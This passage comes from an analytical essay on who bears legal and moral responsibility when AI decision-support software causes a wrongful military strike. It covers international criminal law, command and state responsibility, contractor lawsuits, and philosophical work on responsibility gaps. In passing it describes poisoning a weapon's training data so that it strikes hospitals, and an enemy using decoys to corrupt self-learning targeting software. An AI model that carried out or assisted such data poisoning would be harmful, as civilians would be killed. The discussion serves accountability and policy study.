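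Now suppose the captain knows that one in ten of the vans the software nominates is civilian, and approves the strike without further checks. This is recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A one-in-ten chance is far from virtual certainty, and the ICC held in its 2012 Lubanga judgment that its general rule does not cover recklessness. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had taken a broader view in its 2003 judgment of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. It held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The captain's guilt could therefore depend on which court heard the case. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) argues that the Minab strike may have been criminal if recklessness led to it.

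Repetition makes the ICC's standard harder to apply. If the captain approves 50 such vans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is civilian is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. A prosecutor could argue that the captain was virtually certain to kill civilians at some point, even though no single strike was likely to do so. The defence would reply that the same is true of any long war, even one fought without software. The prosecutor's argument is stronger when the error rate is higher. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, reports the view that a person who deploys a system in an unfamiliar environment where it predictably fails can have the necessary knowledge. If technicians had warned the colonel that software trained in a desert identified almost every van in a green valley as a rocket carrier, the colonel could hardly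 claim that the errors were unexpected.

The guilty person may even be on the other side. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyber specialist corrupts an enemy's training data so that its weapons will strike hospitals and shelters, hoping that the enemy will lose international support over the civilian deaths. Someone who had done this to the colonel's software would have intended the farm workers' deaths, while the captain who approved the strike would have made an honest mistake.

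A court could also find that no one person knew enough to be guilty. Coco describes a "problem of many hands", in which programmers, companies, soldiers and politicians all contribute to the result. The data team might have known that the training images contained few civilian vans, and the intelligence staff might have known that farm workers used the road at dawn, while the captain knew neither. Together they had good reason to doubt the target, but a criminal court can't combine what several people knew to prove that one of them had a guilty mind.

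International law treats even an advanced autonomous weapon as a means of warfare, so any culprit must be a person. Some scholars would still punish the AI itself when no human wrongdoing explains the crime. Coco rejects this because every existing form of liability requires a mental state such as intent or recklessness, and because punishing a system that cannot suffer or feel guilt is meaningless.

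### When does the colonel answer for someone else's crime?

Command responsibility lets a court convict a superior who gave no unlawful order. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern rule to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a tribunal held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets out what a prosecutor must prove against a military commander:

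1. The commander had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.
2. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing crimes or were about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.

Customary law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept as binding, has much the same elements. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether a commander "had reason to know", which meant that some warning had to be available. Both standards would cover a colonel who had a report of earlier killings but left it unread. If no report existed because the colonel had never asked for one, only Article 28 would clearly apply, since it obliges commanders to seek information. Under Article 28, the crimes must also result from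 the commander's failure to exercise proper control, while the two tribunals required no causal link.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. In 2016 the ICC's trial judges listed signs of it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The signs included the power to give orders that people follow, to discipline or replace fighters, and to withdraw forces from battle. Appeal judges acquitted Bemba in 2018, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little a commander far from the fighting could do.

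The colonel has effective control over the captain, but that is not enough for a conviction. If the captain made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish, even if the colonel carelessly ignored warnings about the software. Article 28 can punish a commander for negligence, but normally only after a subordinate has committed a crime with a much more culpable state of mind.

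Buchan and Tsagourias try to solve this by treating an autonomous cyber weapon as the subordinate. A commander can direct, monitor, reprogram or withdraw such a weapon, much as a commander directs soldiers. They also argue that a "crime" here need only be a wrongful act, regardless of state of mind. For example, they would hold a commander liable for failing to stop a soldier with a mental impairment from killing civilians. In their view, the commander answers for neglecting a duty and does not share in the subordinate's guilt.

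Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can withdraw or restrict any weapon, even a rifle, and that this control does not make the weapon a subordinate. Soldiers can learn to apply general rules with common sense and basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter them. She argues that the rule applies only if a person whom a court could punish has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. According to a leading commentary she cites, most judges and scholars hold the superior responsible for the subordinate's crime, not for a separate neglect of duty. That finding undercuts a central part of Buchan and Tsagourias's argument.

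Spadaro's reading of the present law is better. Buchan and Tsagourias's alternative would also help least with the most independent machines, because they accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that loses contact or acts too fast for anyone to supervise, and certainly lacks it over one that pursues its own goal.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators" among decision-support systems. This would extend the law even further, because the colonel's software only put a van on a list, and a court would have to treat that recommendation as part of a crime. Criminal judges are usually reluctant to extend a rule by analogy, because people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids.

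Most of these difficulties disappear when a human subordinate is guilty. If the captain sees children climb into the van and approves the strike anyway, the captain has committed a war crime. A colonel who is listening on the radio, has time to cancel the strike and does nothing is liable for failing to prevent the crime. A colonel who learns of it the next day and suppresses the report can be liable for failing to act on it, at least under customary law. In either case, the colonel's liability is the same as if a human had fired.

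### When nobody commands the whole team

The robot belongs to an ally, so the colonel cannot discipline its operator or order it home. If the lieutenant sees the children and fires, the allied major who commands the lieutenant is the superior most likely to face charges.

Now suppose that the colonel and the major had ordered no strikes, and that the captain and the lieutenant had found each other on the shared network and agreed on the attack themselves, as advocates of self-synchronisation hoped junior officers would. The captain could request the robot but could not demand it. Buchan and Tsagourias note that neither strong influence nor ad hoc control in a single instance is effective control, so requesting one strike did not make the captain the lieutenant's commander.

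The law allows several people to have effective control at once, so a divided chain of command need not protect everyone. But Article 28 requires the same person to have both control and knowledge. The colonel may have known from the captain's reports that targets in the valley were doubtful, but had no power over the robot. The major could have grounded it, but nobody on that side had passed on the doubts. A prosecutor might argue that the major should have asked what the robot was being used for. That would be reasonable to expect over a month of joint operations, but much less so if the two junior officers met on the network four minutes before the strike.

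The major still has a duty to act after the attack. Even if there was little chance to prevent it, the major can investigate and refer the case for prosecution after learning what the lieutenant did. Networked forces may find this duty easier to fulfil than the duty to prevent crimes, provided that each army can obtain the other's records.

Software that reassigns units during a battle, as in mosaic warfare, would cause a further problem, because the ICC has required a commander to have effective control at least when the crimes were about to happen. If the software moves the robot from the major's cell to the colonel's at 10:00 and the robot fires at 10:01, the colonel is its commander on the organisation chart but may have had no real ability to stop it. Allies could reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand who may halt a shared weapon and testing whether that person can do so.

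### What does a state have to answer for?

Under the law of state responsibility, a country can be held responsible for breaking its obligations without anyone identifying a guilty individual. The main rules, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, make a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, including soldiers who exceed their orders. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a war responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it.

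These rules handle the problem of many hands much better than criminal law does. If the intelligence staff failed to mention the farm workers and the captain failed to ask, the colonel's state is responsible for both failures. The state can't avoid responsibility by showing that neither person knew enough to be criminally liable. It also can't blame a private software company, because the state's own officers chose to rely on the product.

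For the same reason, it matters less to a state's responsibility whether investigators blame people or machines. According to the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog, the internal American inquiry into Minab reportedly attributed the mistake to human error involving outdated data, not to the technology. The United States would be responsible for an unlawful strike in either case. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the reported findings showed a violation, not "a blameless mistake".

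In the van case, two states may be responsible for the same deaths, the captain's state for deciding on the attack and the lieutenant's state for carrying it out. If the ally had placed the robot and its crew fully at the colonel's disposal, responsibility for the firing could shift to the colonel's state. If the two junior officers had only cooperated, each state would normally be responsible for its own officer's actions. Two governments can therefore be responsible for a self-synchronised strike even when no commander is liable.

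The families may still get nothing. A state owes reparation only for a violation, so a reasonable mistake creates no duty to pay. States are also immune from suit in each other's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue it in Italian courts. The farm workers' own government could take up their claim if it had the political will, but there might be no court able to hear the case unless both states consented.

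### Punishment within the armed forces

An army can punish an officer without proving a war crime. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026) suggests that Article 92 of the American military code is a more realistic charge for Minab than anything in the Rome Statute. A prosecutor would have to show that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. If standing orders required the captain to compare the van with recent footage, and the captain neglected to do so, that could be enough.

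Navies go further and often hold captains responsible for mistakes they did not make. *The Culture of Command* (Pyle, 2019) describes the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald*'s collision with a merchant ship near Japan in 2017, which killed seven sailors. The commanding officer had gone to bed, and the officer in charge of the bridge had broken the rules by not calling him. The Navy still removed the commanding officer and charged him, although it later dropped the charges for reasons unrelated to their merits.

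Pyle, a Navy lawyer, then imagines that an automatic system had been steering and made the same mistake. She would hold the commanding officer responsible in that case too, since a program follows its rules more consistently than a tired sailor. She defends a mix of criminal law, administrative penalties and policy as imperfect but flexible enough for autonomous machines.

An army can discipline the careless colonel whom the ICC would probably acquit. Discipline works less well across an alliance, because the colonel's army cannot punish the lieutenant. It also relies on a force to judge its own members, and a general who approved the software may be reluctant to open an inquiry into how well it worked. Military discipline also does not cover most of the people who built the software, because they usually work for a company.

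### What about the people who built the software?

A programmer who deliberately writes software to kill civilians can be guilty under the ordinary rules of criminal responsibility. Command responsibility is much less likely to apply. Buchan and Tsagourias would extend it to a programmer only in exceptional cases, such as when the programmer decides how a weapon behaves and the commander decides when to use it without questioning the programming. Manufacturers and the officials who approve weapons do not have this kind of control over a particular operation.

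In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* (2022), law professor Chris Jenks discusses another possibility, which Geoff Corn calls procurement or acquisition accountability. A weapon's testers would be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that it might mistake a school for a command post, and failed to limit that risk when they could have. The threat of punishment would then fall on people who have time to think. But this could make negligent testing a crime even though negligent targeting often is not, and lawmakers would have to justify holding engineers to a stricter standard than commanders.

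Families who sue the company for damages do not have to prove a war crime, but they face other obstacles. In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects a contractor from many claims over a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew of and the government did not. The company would have a good defence if the Army chose the loose threshold that flagged the van, but not if the company hid a test in which its software kept mistaking vans for launchers.

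In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court limited military contractors' protection from negligence suits. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was injured in a suicide bombing at a base in Afghanistan in 2016. He sued Fluor, the contractor that employed the bomber, for negligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court refused to block such claims merely because they arose in a war zone. Federal interests in war zones bar a claim only where the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own". The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads the ruling as protecting contractors only for conduct that the government required or authorised.

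A software company that skipped a test its contract required could therefore be easier to sue than before. But the case involved an American soldier and the supervision of an employee, so it does not show that foreign families could win a lawsuit over a targeting mistake. They would also have to prove what went wrong inside a secret system. The government keeps its immunity for combat activities.

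Two months later, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out another way to sue. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had alleged that Cisco helped China persecute them by developing surveillance technology. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring certain international-law claims in American courts. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that the Court held, by six votes to three, that judges cannot create new kinds of claim under that statute. The Court also found no liability for aiding and abetting under a separate law on torture victims. The farm workers' families could therefore not use either law to sue the software company for helping to commit a war crime, even if they could prove that the company had helped.

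### Could everyone in the chain have a duty?

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, think that lawyers focus too much on the final decision. They propose three tests of blame for a person in a human-machine team: whether the person knew the relevant facts, had a suitable alternative and was free to choose it. The captain did not know who was in the van, but could have asked the robot to circle again. If the screen had shown that the rockets would launch in 30 seconds, circling again might no longer have been a suitable alternative. Walker-Munro and Assaad, like Bode, question whether the captain would then really be deciding.

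Walker-Munro and Assaad take their solution from Australian road freight. Under "chain of responsibility" laws, everyone who deals with a shipment must make their own part of the work as safe as is reasonably practicable. After an accident, investigators look along the whole chain for breaches, which can lead to civil penalties or criminal charges. They would apply this approach to military systems, from design and testing to use abroad. The manufacturer would have to test for civilian vans, and the army would have to run its own tests instead of relying on the manufacturer's. The captain would be expected to verify the target by some other means. All three could be fully liable, since one person's fault does not reduce another's.

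This proposal fits how such mistakes happen better than a search for one guilty mind does. It might also be fairer to the captain, because much less is practicable in combat than in an office. The proposal has limits, which Walker-Munro and Assaad partly acknowledge. A manufacturer could still argue that no reasonable test available at the time would have found the defect, and military secrecy could hide the evidence. They also want a person to be able to intervene at any time, which rules out the drones that finish an attack after losing their radio link. A fine for inadequate testing would also do little to address the eight deaths.

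### Is the existing law enough?

JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the rules on who bears responsibility have not caught up with the weapons. Pyle thinks the existing system is adequate. They disagree mainly about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the colonel's position could have predicted the mistake.

Pyle's argument is sound if the software stays the same. If the brigade tests it on local traffic and tells the colonel that it misidentifies one van in ten, the colonel can require a second look at every van. Anyone who later investigates the strike can check whether the colonel did so. This is easier with a machine than with a human spotter, because the brigade can run the same pictures through the machine again.

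Jenks describes a weapon that keeps learning after its official review. It updates its list of targets while it circles, and the enemy may trick it into learning the wrong thing. Suppose the colonel's software passes its tests on Monday. The enemy has parked decoys by the road, and overnight the software learns from new images that white vans with roof racks carry rockets. On Tuesday it nominates the farm workers' van as a target. Neither the colonel nor the testers could have predicted that mistake. Jenks concludes that nobody is criminally liable for the first accident if such behaviour was not reasonably foreseeable.

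He does not think this is necessarily a gap in the law. If a human crew and an AI-enabled weapon each mistook a school for a command post, he asks, why should we accept some uncertainty from the crew and none from the machine? The law has never held someone guilty for every civilian death, and the principle that people remain responsible for weapons does not guarantee that it will. Whether it would still be fair to blame someone for Tuesday's strike is a moral question.

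A prosecutor could describe the risk more broadly. The colonel could not have foreseen the mistake about roof racks, but could have foreseen that software which retrains itself overnight might learn something false. Buchan and Tsagourias say that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon whose behaviour is untested or cannot be reliably predicted, and would limit the updates it installs automatically. On this view, the colonel was at fault for relying on Monday's test when using Tuesday's software. This argument is persuasive if the brigade could have repeated the test in an hour, but much less so if procurement officials had chosen the overnight updates and the colonel could neither test them nor turn them off.

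By Wednesday the colonel knows about the farm workers. If the colonel changes nothing and the software picks out a second van full of civilians, the mistake was plainly foreseeable, but the ICC might still have to acquit. The colonel was not virtually certain that the second van was civilian, and command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a crime, which this case still lacks. A military court could convict the colonel of neglecting a duty, and the state would very probably have to answer for the deaths. The colonel could escape a war crimes conviction because the ICC requires something worse than recklessness, and the same would be true if a human spotter had made both mistakes.

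## Can anyone fairly be blamed when a decision was shared?

To judge whether anyone deserves moral blame for Tuesday's strike, suppose that everyone involved did their job well. The company had warned the army that the software keeps learning, and the army wanted it to, because the enemy changed vehicles every week. The colonel's staff tested it on Monday with good results, but they could not repeat the test after every night's update because a full test takes two days. An intelligence sergeant heard that farm workers had begun driving through the valley at dawn for the harvest, and filed the news as routine because nobody was planning a strike there. When the software nominated the white van, the captain asked for fresh footage, which showed long tubes under a tarpaulin on the roof rack. The tubes were irrigation pipes. The captain approved the strike, the allied lieutenant carried it out,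 and eight people died.

Blaming people morally means judging that they did wrong and deserve criticism or punishment. Someone who deserves no blame may still owe the families an explanation.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), described the difficulty with civilian machines in mind. His argument has four steps:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
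2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
3. Some machines change their own rules while they work, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything they will do.
4. Nobody has enough control over some of what these machines do, so we cannot fairly hold anybody responsible for it.

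A candle illustrates the second step. If a man burns his house down with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that learn the building's traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The engineers may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but they can't predict which mistakes the lifts will make while learning. They can't remove the mistakes either, because the lifts learn by making them.

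Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth is steering a Mars rover with a 20-minute radio delay and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we blame no one and share the cost. He doesn't sharply distinguish such accidents from responsibility gaps, so it is hard to say whether Tuesday's strike was an accident or a responsibility gap.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, we owe our enemies at least that much respect, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

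Sparrow then rules out each candidate for blame. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine learned the behaviour after it left them, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. The commander's orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it, so punishing the commander would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that would make us sympathise with it. Since this leaves no one to hold responsible, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

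One objection is that a machine that really makes its own decisions should be responsible for them, and that otherwise the people who set it up made the decisions. Sparrow answers by comparing these machines to child soldiers. Children make enough of their own choices that the adults who send them to fight do not control them, but they understand too little to be fully responsible. This is a good answer for a machine with something like a child's mind. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

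Sparrow limited his argument. He thought the weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, whose users accept that some shells will land off target and answer for the results. He also allowed for accidents, and objected only to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible. But he expected a version of the problem even when people make the final decision, as when a fighter pilot relies on a computer to mark which aircraft are hostile. The captain was in much the same position on Tuesday. Matthias's argument fits the strike better than Sparrow's, because the brigade's software sorted pictures and had no reasons of its own, and Matthias requires only that nobody could predict what the software would learn.

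### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands, which Coco described in crimes involving AI, can arise without machines. Thompson (1980) gave it that name in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. It also happens in war, as when American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 after several people made mistakes.

When a shared decision causes harm, Thompson would look at each official separately and ask whether that person's act or omission helped to cause the harm, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, both distort responsibility.

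Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, examines the excuses officials give, including that somebody else would have done the same. If ten captains were on duty and each would have approved the van, all ten could use this excuse, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nobody else been ready to do the same.

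He also holds leaders responsible for mistakes they did not exactly foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all the options, and they are still responsible for the one they took.

With these rules, we could blame many people who now escape blame, but Thompson admits that this is not enough. Several small faults can add up to a disaster far worse than the people who committed them could fairly be blamed for, and on Tuesday nobody committed even a small fault.

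### Why one remedy may not be enough

Tuesday's strike combines the two problems, which we can separate by changing one fact at a time. If engineers had frozen the software after Monday's test, it would not have learned the false rule about roof racks. But the sergeant's report would still have been in the routine file, and a human spotter who saw the tubes could have made the same mistake.

Now suppose the software kept learning, but one officer ran the whole operation and read every report. This officer might have spared the van because of the harvest, but still would not have known what the software had learned overnight, and the next mistake might be one that no report could reveal.

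An army can make its software more predictable by freezing it, but this does not bring scattered information together. Putting one officer in charge makes it clear whom to question, but that officer may understand the software no better than anyone else. Some remedies for one problem make the other worse. For example, if the army adds three reviewers to catch the software's mistakes, each can later say they relied on the other two.

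### Is there always a human decision to blame?

Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a gap, because human decisions always lead up to a machine's use, a point they take from a 2025 work by Assaad and Williams. The strongest form of this reply starts from the fact that somebody chose to use software that learns overnight. If that was an unreasonable risk, we can blame whoever took it. If it was reasonable, the deaths were an accident of the kind that every weapon sometimes causes, and we ought to blame nobody.

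Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), similarly thinks that any gap in responsibility results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, because commanders should not use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the conditions they face. He adds that there is also a moral objection to refusing to use AI when it would have spared civilians.

Under the reply, Tuesday's case involved many human decisions, none of them wrong. Its defenders would accept this result, and they may well be right to do so for a single strike.

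It is less satisfactory for a long campaign. Suppose that software of this kind learns something false and kills civilians once in every 500 strikes, and that the army carries out 10,000 strikes. Nobody can predict which strikes will kill civilians, but anyone who knows the rate can expect about 20 that do. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help assign responsibility, because they guarantee nothing about a single case. They don't justify blaming the captain, but they are a good reason to find out who decided that 20 such strikes were acceptable, since that person had time to think and the power to refuse.

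It may turn out that nobody decided whether the risk was acceptable. The procurement office may have assumed that commanders would judge it, while commanders assumed that the office already had. Humans would then have made all the decisions in the chain, but nobody would have made this one, which mattered most.

### Can a commander accept responsibility in advance?

Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish a commander for something the commander could not control. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that the commander could agree beforehand to accept responsibility for what the machine does, even without any other causal connection to its actions. In return, the commander would receive the social prestige of a high office.

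Navies already do something similar, as when the U.S. Navy removed the *Fitzgerald*'s commanding officer after the collision. Filler explains that leaders lose their posts for failing to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure.

If the colonel had made such an agreement, the farm workers' families would know whom to question. The colonel would also have had a strong reason to find out more about the overnight updates before Tuesday.

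But the colonel did nothing wrong, and no agreement can make the colonel guilty. If a neighbour promises to pay for any windows that local children break, she owes the money when a ball goes through one, but she isn't to blame for the damage. In the same way, the colonel's promise could create a duty to explain, apologise or resign. The promise must also be made freely, which is doubtful if refusing would end an officer's career. Thompson points to the opposite danger, that people may be allowed to "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

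### Can a group be responsible as a group?

Perhaps the brigade was to blame even though none of its members was. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is, a situation he called the "problem of no hands". In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) distinguishes the moral agency of institutions from that of individual people and machines.

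A simple vote shows how this might happen. Suppose three officers in different headquarters have to judge a target. The rules allow a strike only if the building is in military use, no civilians are nearby and the target is worth the damage. Each officer judges whether each condition is met, and a program takes the majority answer for each.

| Officer | In military use? | Free of civilians? | Worth the damage? | Own conclusion |
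|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Do not strike |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Do not strike |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Do not strike |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike |

All three officers think the strike would be wrong, but the program reports that the conditions are met. If the officers see only the final result, each may assume the other two were in favour.

Braham and van Hees (*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, 2009) think conclusions like Pettit's are hasty. In this example, we could still look for the person who chose to count votes on each question rather than on the strike itself. That person may have had good reasons, but should have checked whether the method could produce a strike that everyone opposed.

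This reply works fairly well for Tuesday's missing harvest report. The members of the brigade together knew enough, and a group can be at fault for failing to combine what its members know. The reply works less well for the rule about roof racks, because nobody in the brigade knew about it.

Thompson thinks we can fine or condemn an organisation without settling whether it is a moral agent. But he objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Individuals also have to carry out any reforms. If the army pays compensation but no particular person has to change how the brigade files its reports, the next harvest report may end up in the same file.

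### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often find someone to blame, although the philosophers above worry that there will be nobody. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure of the whole system, despite having had little control over it. According to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, this can happen by accident or on purpose.

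Elish studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009. On Tuesday the captain would be the obvious person to blame, because "Officer approved strike on farm workers" is true and fits in a headline, while explaining the decoys, the overnight update and the harvest report takes several paragraphs.

The promise of a "human in the loop" makes this more likely. Elish observes that the phrase assures people that human judgement can always override the automation. People who believe this will conclude after a disaster that the human should have overridden it. Filler describes how senior leaders can benefit by claiming they lacked the knowledge or control to prevent the harm, which pushes blame down to the operators. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that AI in command may separate the chain of command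 from the chain of accountability.

Not every operator who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. If the captain had approved the strike without looking at the footage, much of the blame would be fair. How fair the blame is depends on how much time and information the operator had, and on whether the operator could really refuse. For instance, the American missile crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had very little time to question their system's warning.

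Champagne and Tonkens's proposal could create a crumple zone on purpose. If the colonel has to accept responsibility for software that the colonel cannot test or switch off, the people who chose the software have less to fear from its mistakes.

### The accountability surface

*The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (Holland Michel, 2024) offers a way to look for this problem before anyone dies. The "accountability surface" is the degree to which the people involved in a use of force can be made to answer for undue harm. Holland Michel would ask whether a technology will expand or contract that surface, whereas many debates begin with whether a weapon is autonomous. Holland Michel's question applies to decision-support software as well as to weapons.

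He recommends listing the ways an operation could fail and asking of each one, "With whom would the buck stop?" For example, drones have struck civilians because their cameras were not sharp enough for operators to tell civilians from soldiers. In that case, the person to question may be whoever decided that the cameras were good enough.

The brigade could have made a list like this before Tuesday:

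| Possible failure | Who could reduce the risk | Who would probably have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The software learns something false overnight | The office that permits the updates | Nobody, because no one signs for an update |
| A report about civilians does not reach the captain | The head of intelligence, who sets the filing rules | The sergeant who filed it |
| Harmless cargo looks like rockets | The captain, by asking for more footage | The captain |
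| An allied robot attacks a doubtful target | The allied major | Nobody the brigade can question |

The people in the last column have less power over these risks than those in the middle column, except in the case of the cargo. The brigade could correct this by requiring a named official to sign for each update and by agreeing with the ally on who may question whom.

Software can also widen the scope for holding people responsible. A human spotter may not be able to explain why a van looked suspicious, but if software flagged the van, an inquiry can question the people who chose its training images, its threshold for a match and its update schedule. Adding people to the process does not widen that scope by itself, because each of them can also blame someone else.

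### Why a log is not enough

Defence officials often promise that AI systems will be traceable. Filler defines traceability as the ability to use a system's logs, data and steps to reconstruct how it reached an output, and he treats accountability as a separate matter. He thinks AI may well improve traceability, because people under stress often can't give a reliable account of their own reasoning, and a computer can record what information it used and which options it rejected.

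Tuesday's log might show that the software nominated the van at 05:12 and that the captain asked for footage at 05:13 and approved the strike at 05:16. That record would help the captain by proving that the check took place.

It might not explain the software's mistake. Matthias points out that a neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, not as rules that someone can read, so people can only infer the rules by testing how the network responds. To find the false rule, investigators would need a copy of the software as it was on Tuesday morning and pictures of vans with and without roof racks.

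Even a perfect reconstruction of events may leave nobody answerable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the U.S. Congress set up a ten-member commission, which interviewed hundreds of people and reviewed thousands of documents. Its members described in detail, in a 567-page report, how the government had failed to prevent the attacks, but they deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One co-chair later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks an analysis that assigns no individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision-makers.

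To make someone answerable for Tuesday's strike, the army would need four things as well as the log.

Fair blame for a shared decision would need a named person with the power to change whatever went wrong. Filler wants identifiable people to answer for accepting risks, compromises in the design and shortcuts in operations. Thompson would appoint overseers in advance to monitor how an organisation works and change it or recommend changes. They should be independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best usually work and have friends there.

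The named person would need to face a forum, a body that can demand answers and see the evidence. For Tuesday's strike, the forum would need access to both armies and to the company. Reed argues in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* that problems of accountability arise throughout a weapon's life, and calls for a mechanism to assign accountability.

The forum would need a standard that people knew beforehand, or it would judge them by hindsight. Filler's suggested standard for commanders is that they should not delegate lethal action to a system unless they can explain when and why it is reliable. Finally, the forum would need a sanction, such as removing an officer from command or withdrawing permission to use the software.

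With all four in place, an inquiry into Tuesday's strike might still find that nobody deserved blame. But if it discovers that a 20-minute check with 200 pictures of civilian vans would have exposed the false rule, it could order this check after every update and make one officer responsible for it. If that officer skips the check in October and the software picks out another van full of farm workers, the inquiry can fairly blame the officer, even though nobody could have predicted what the software would learn.

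## Should people control machines, command them or bind them in advance?

It is fair to hold an officer responsible for a machine only if the officer had some power over what it did. Armies have to decide beforehand what that power will be and when the officer will use it. Under meaningful human control, a person judges each attack, usually shortly before it happens. Under meaningful human command, a person states the purpose and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them. A third proposal, the advance control directive, is a document in which a commander makes the machine's choices before it sets out. In all three, authority starts with a person, but Lambert and Scholz would have let people and machines acquire it by agreement. The proposals differ most when the radio link fails and nobody can correct the machine.

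### Control over each attack

Roff and Moyes (2016) wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* for diplomats discussing such weapons in Geneva. Moyes ran Article 36, a London organisation that had called for human control over individual attacks. Like Madison and colleagues, they say that a person who blindly follows a computer's prompts is not in control. They explain that the word "meaningful" is there mainly to show that governments still have to agree on how much control is enough.

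They list four elements of human control:

1. The technology is predictable and reliable, and users can find out why it did something.
2. The user has accurate information about the intended result, the technology and the place where it will operate.
3. A person starts the action while that information is still relevant, and there is a way to intervene in time.
4. People face consequences, by a certain standard, for what they did or failed to do.

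A weapon can meet the third element without a permanent radio link, because Roff and Moyes accept intervention by "another system, process, or human". "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A missile that steers into an empty field when its camera loses the target could qualify. But if nobody intervenes, investigators must be able to identify the people who should have.

Roff and Moyes set their strictest limit on attacks. The law of war places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a human has to make a legal judgement about every attack, at the tactical level. Under this limit, a general's order to destroy all the radars in a province is not enough, and a drone that has destroyed one radar may not attack another until a person orders it to.

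Nobody has defined how big an attack can be. Firing at four radars in one field could count as a single attack, but if they were spread across a province it probably could not. Roff and Moyes fear that armies will apply the word "attack" more broadly as weapons become more capable, and they want the requirement for control to prevent this. They note that commanders find it harder to predict results over a wider area or a longer time.

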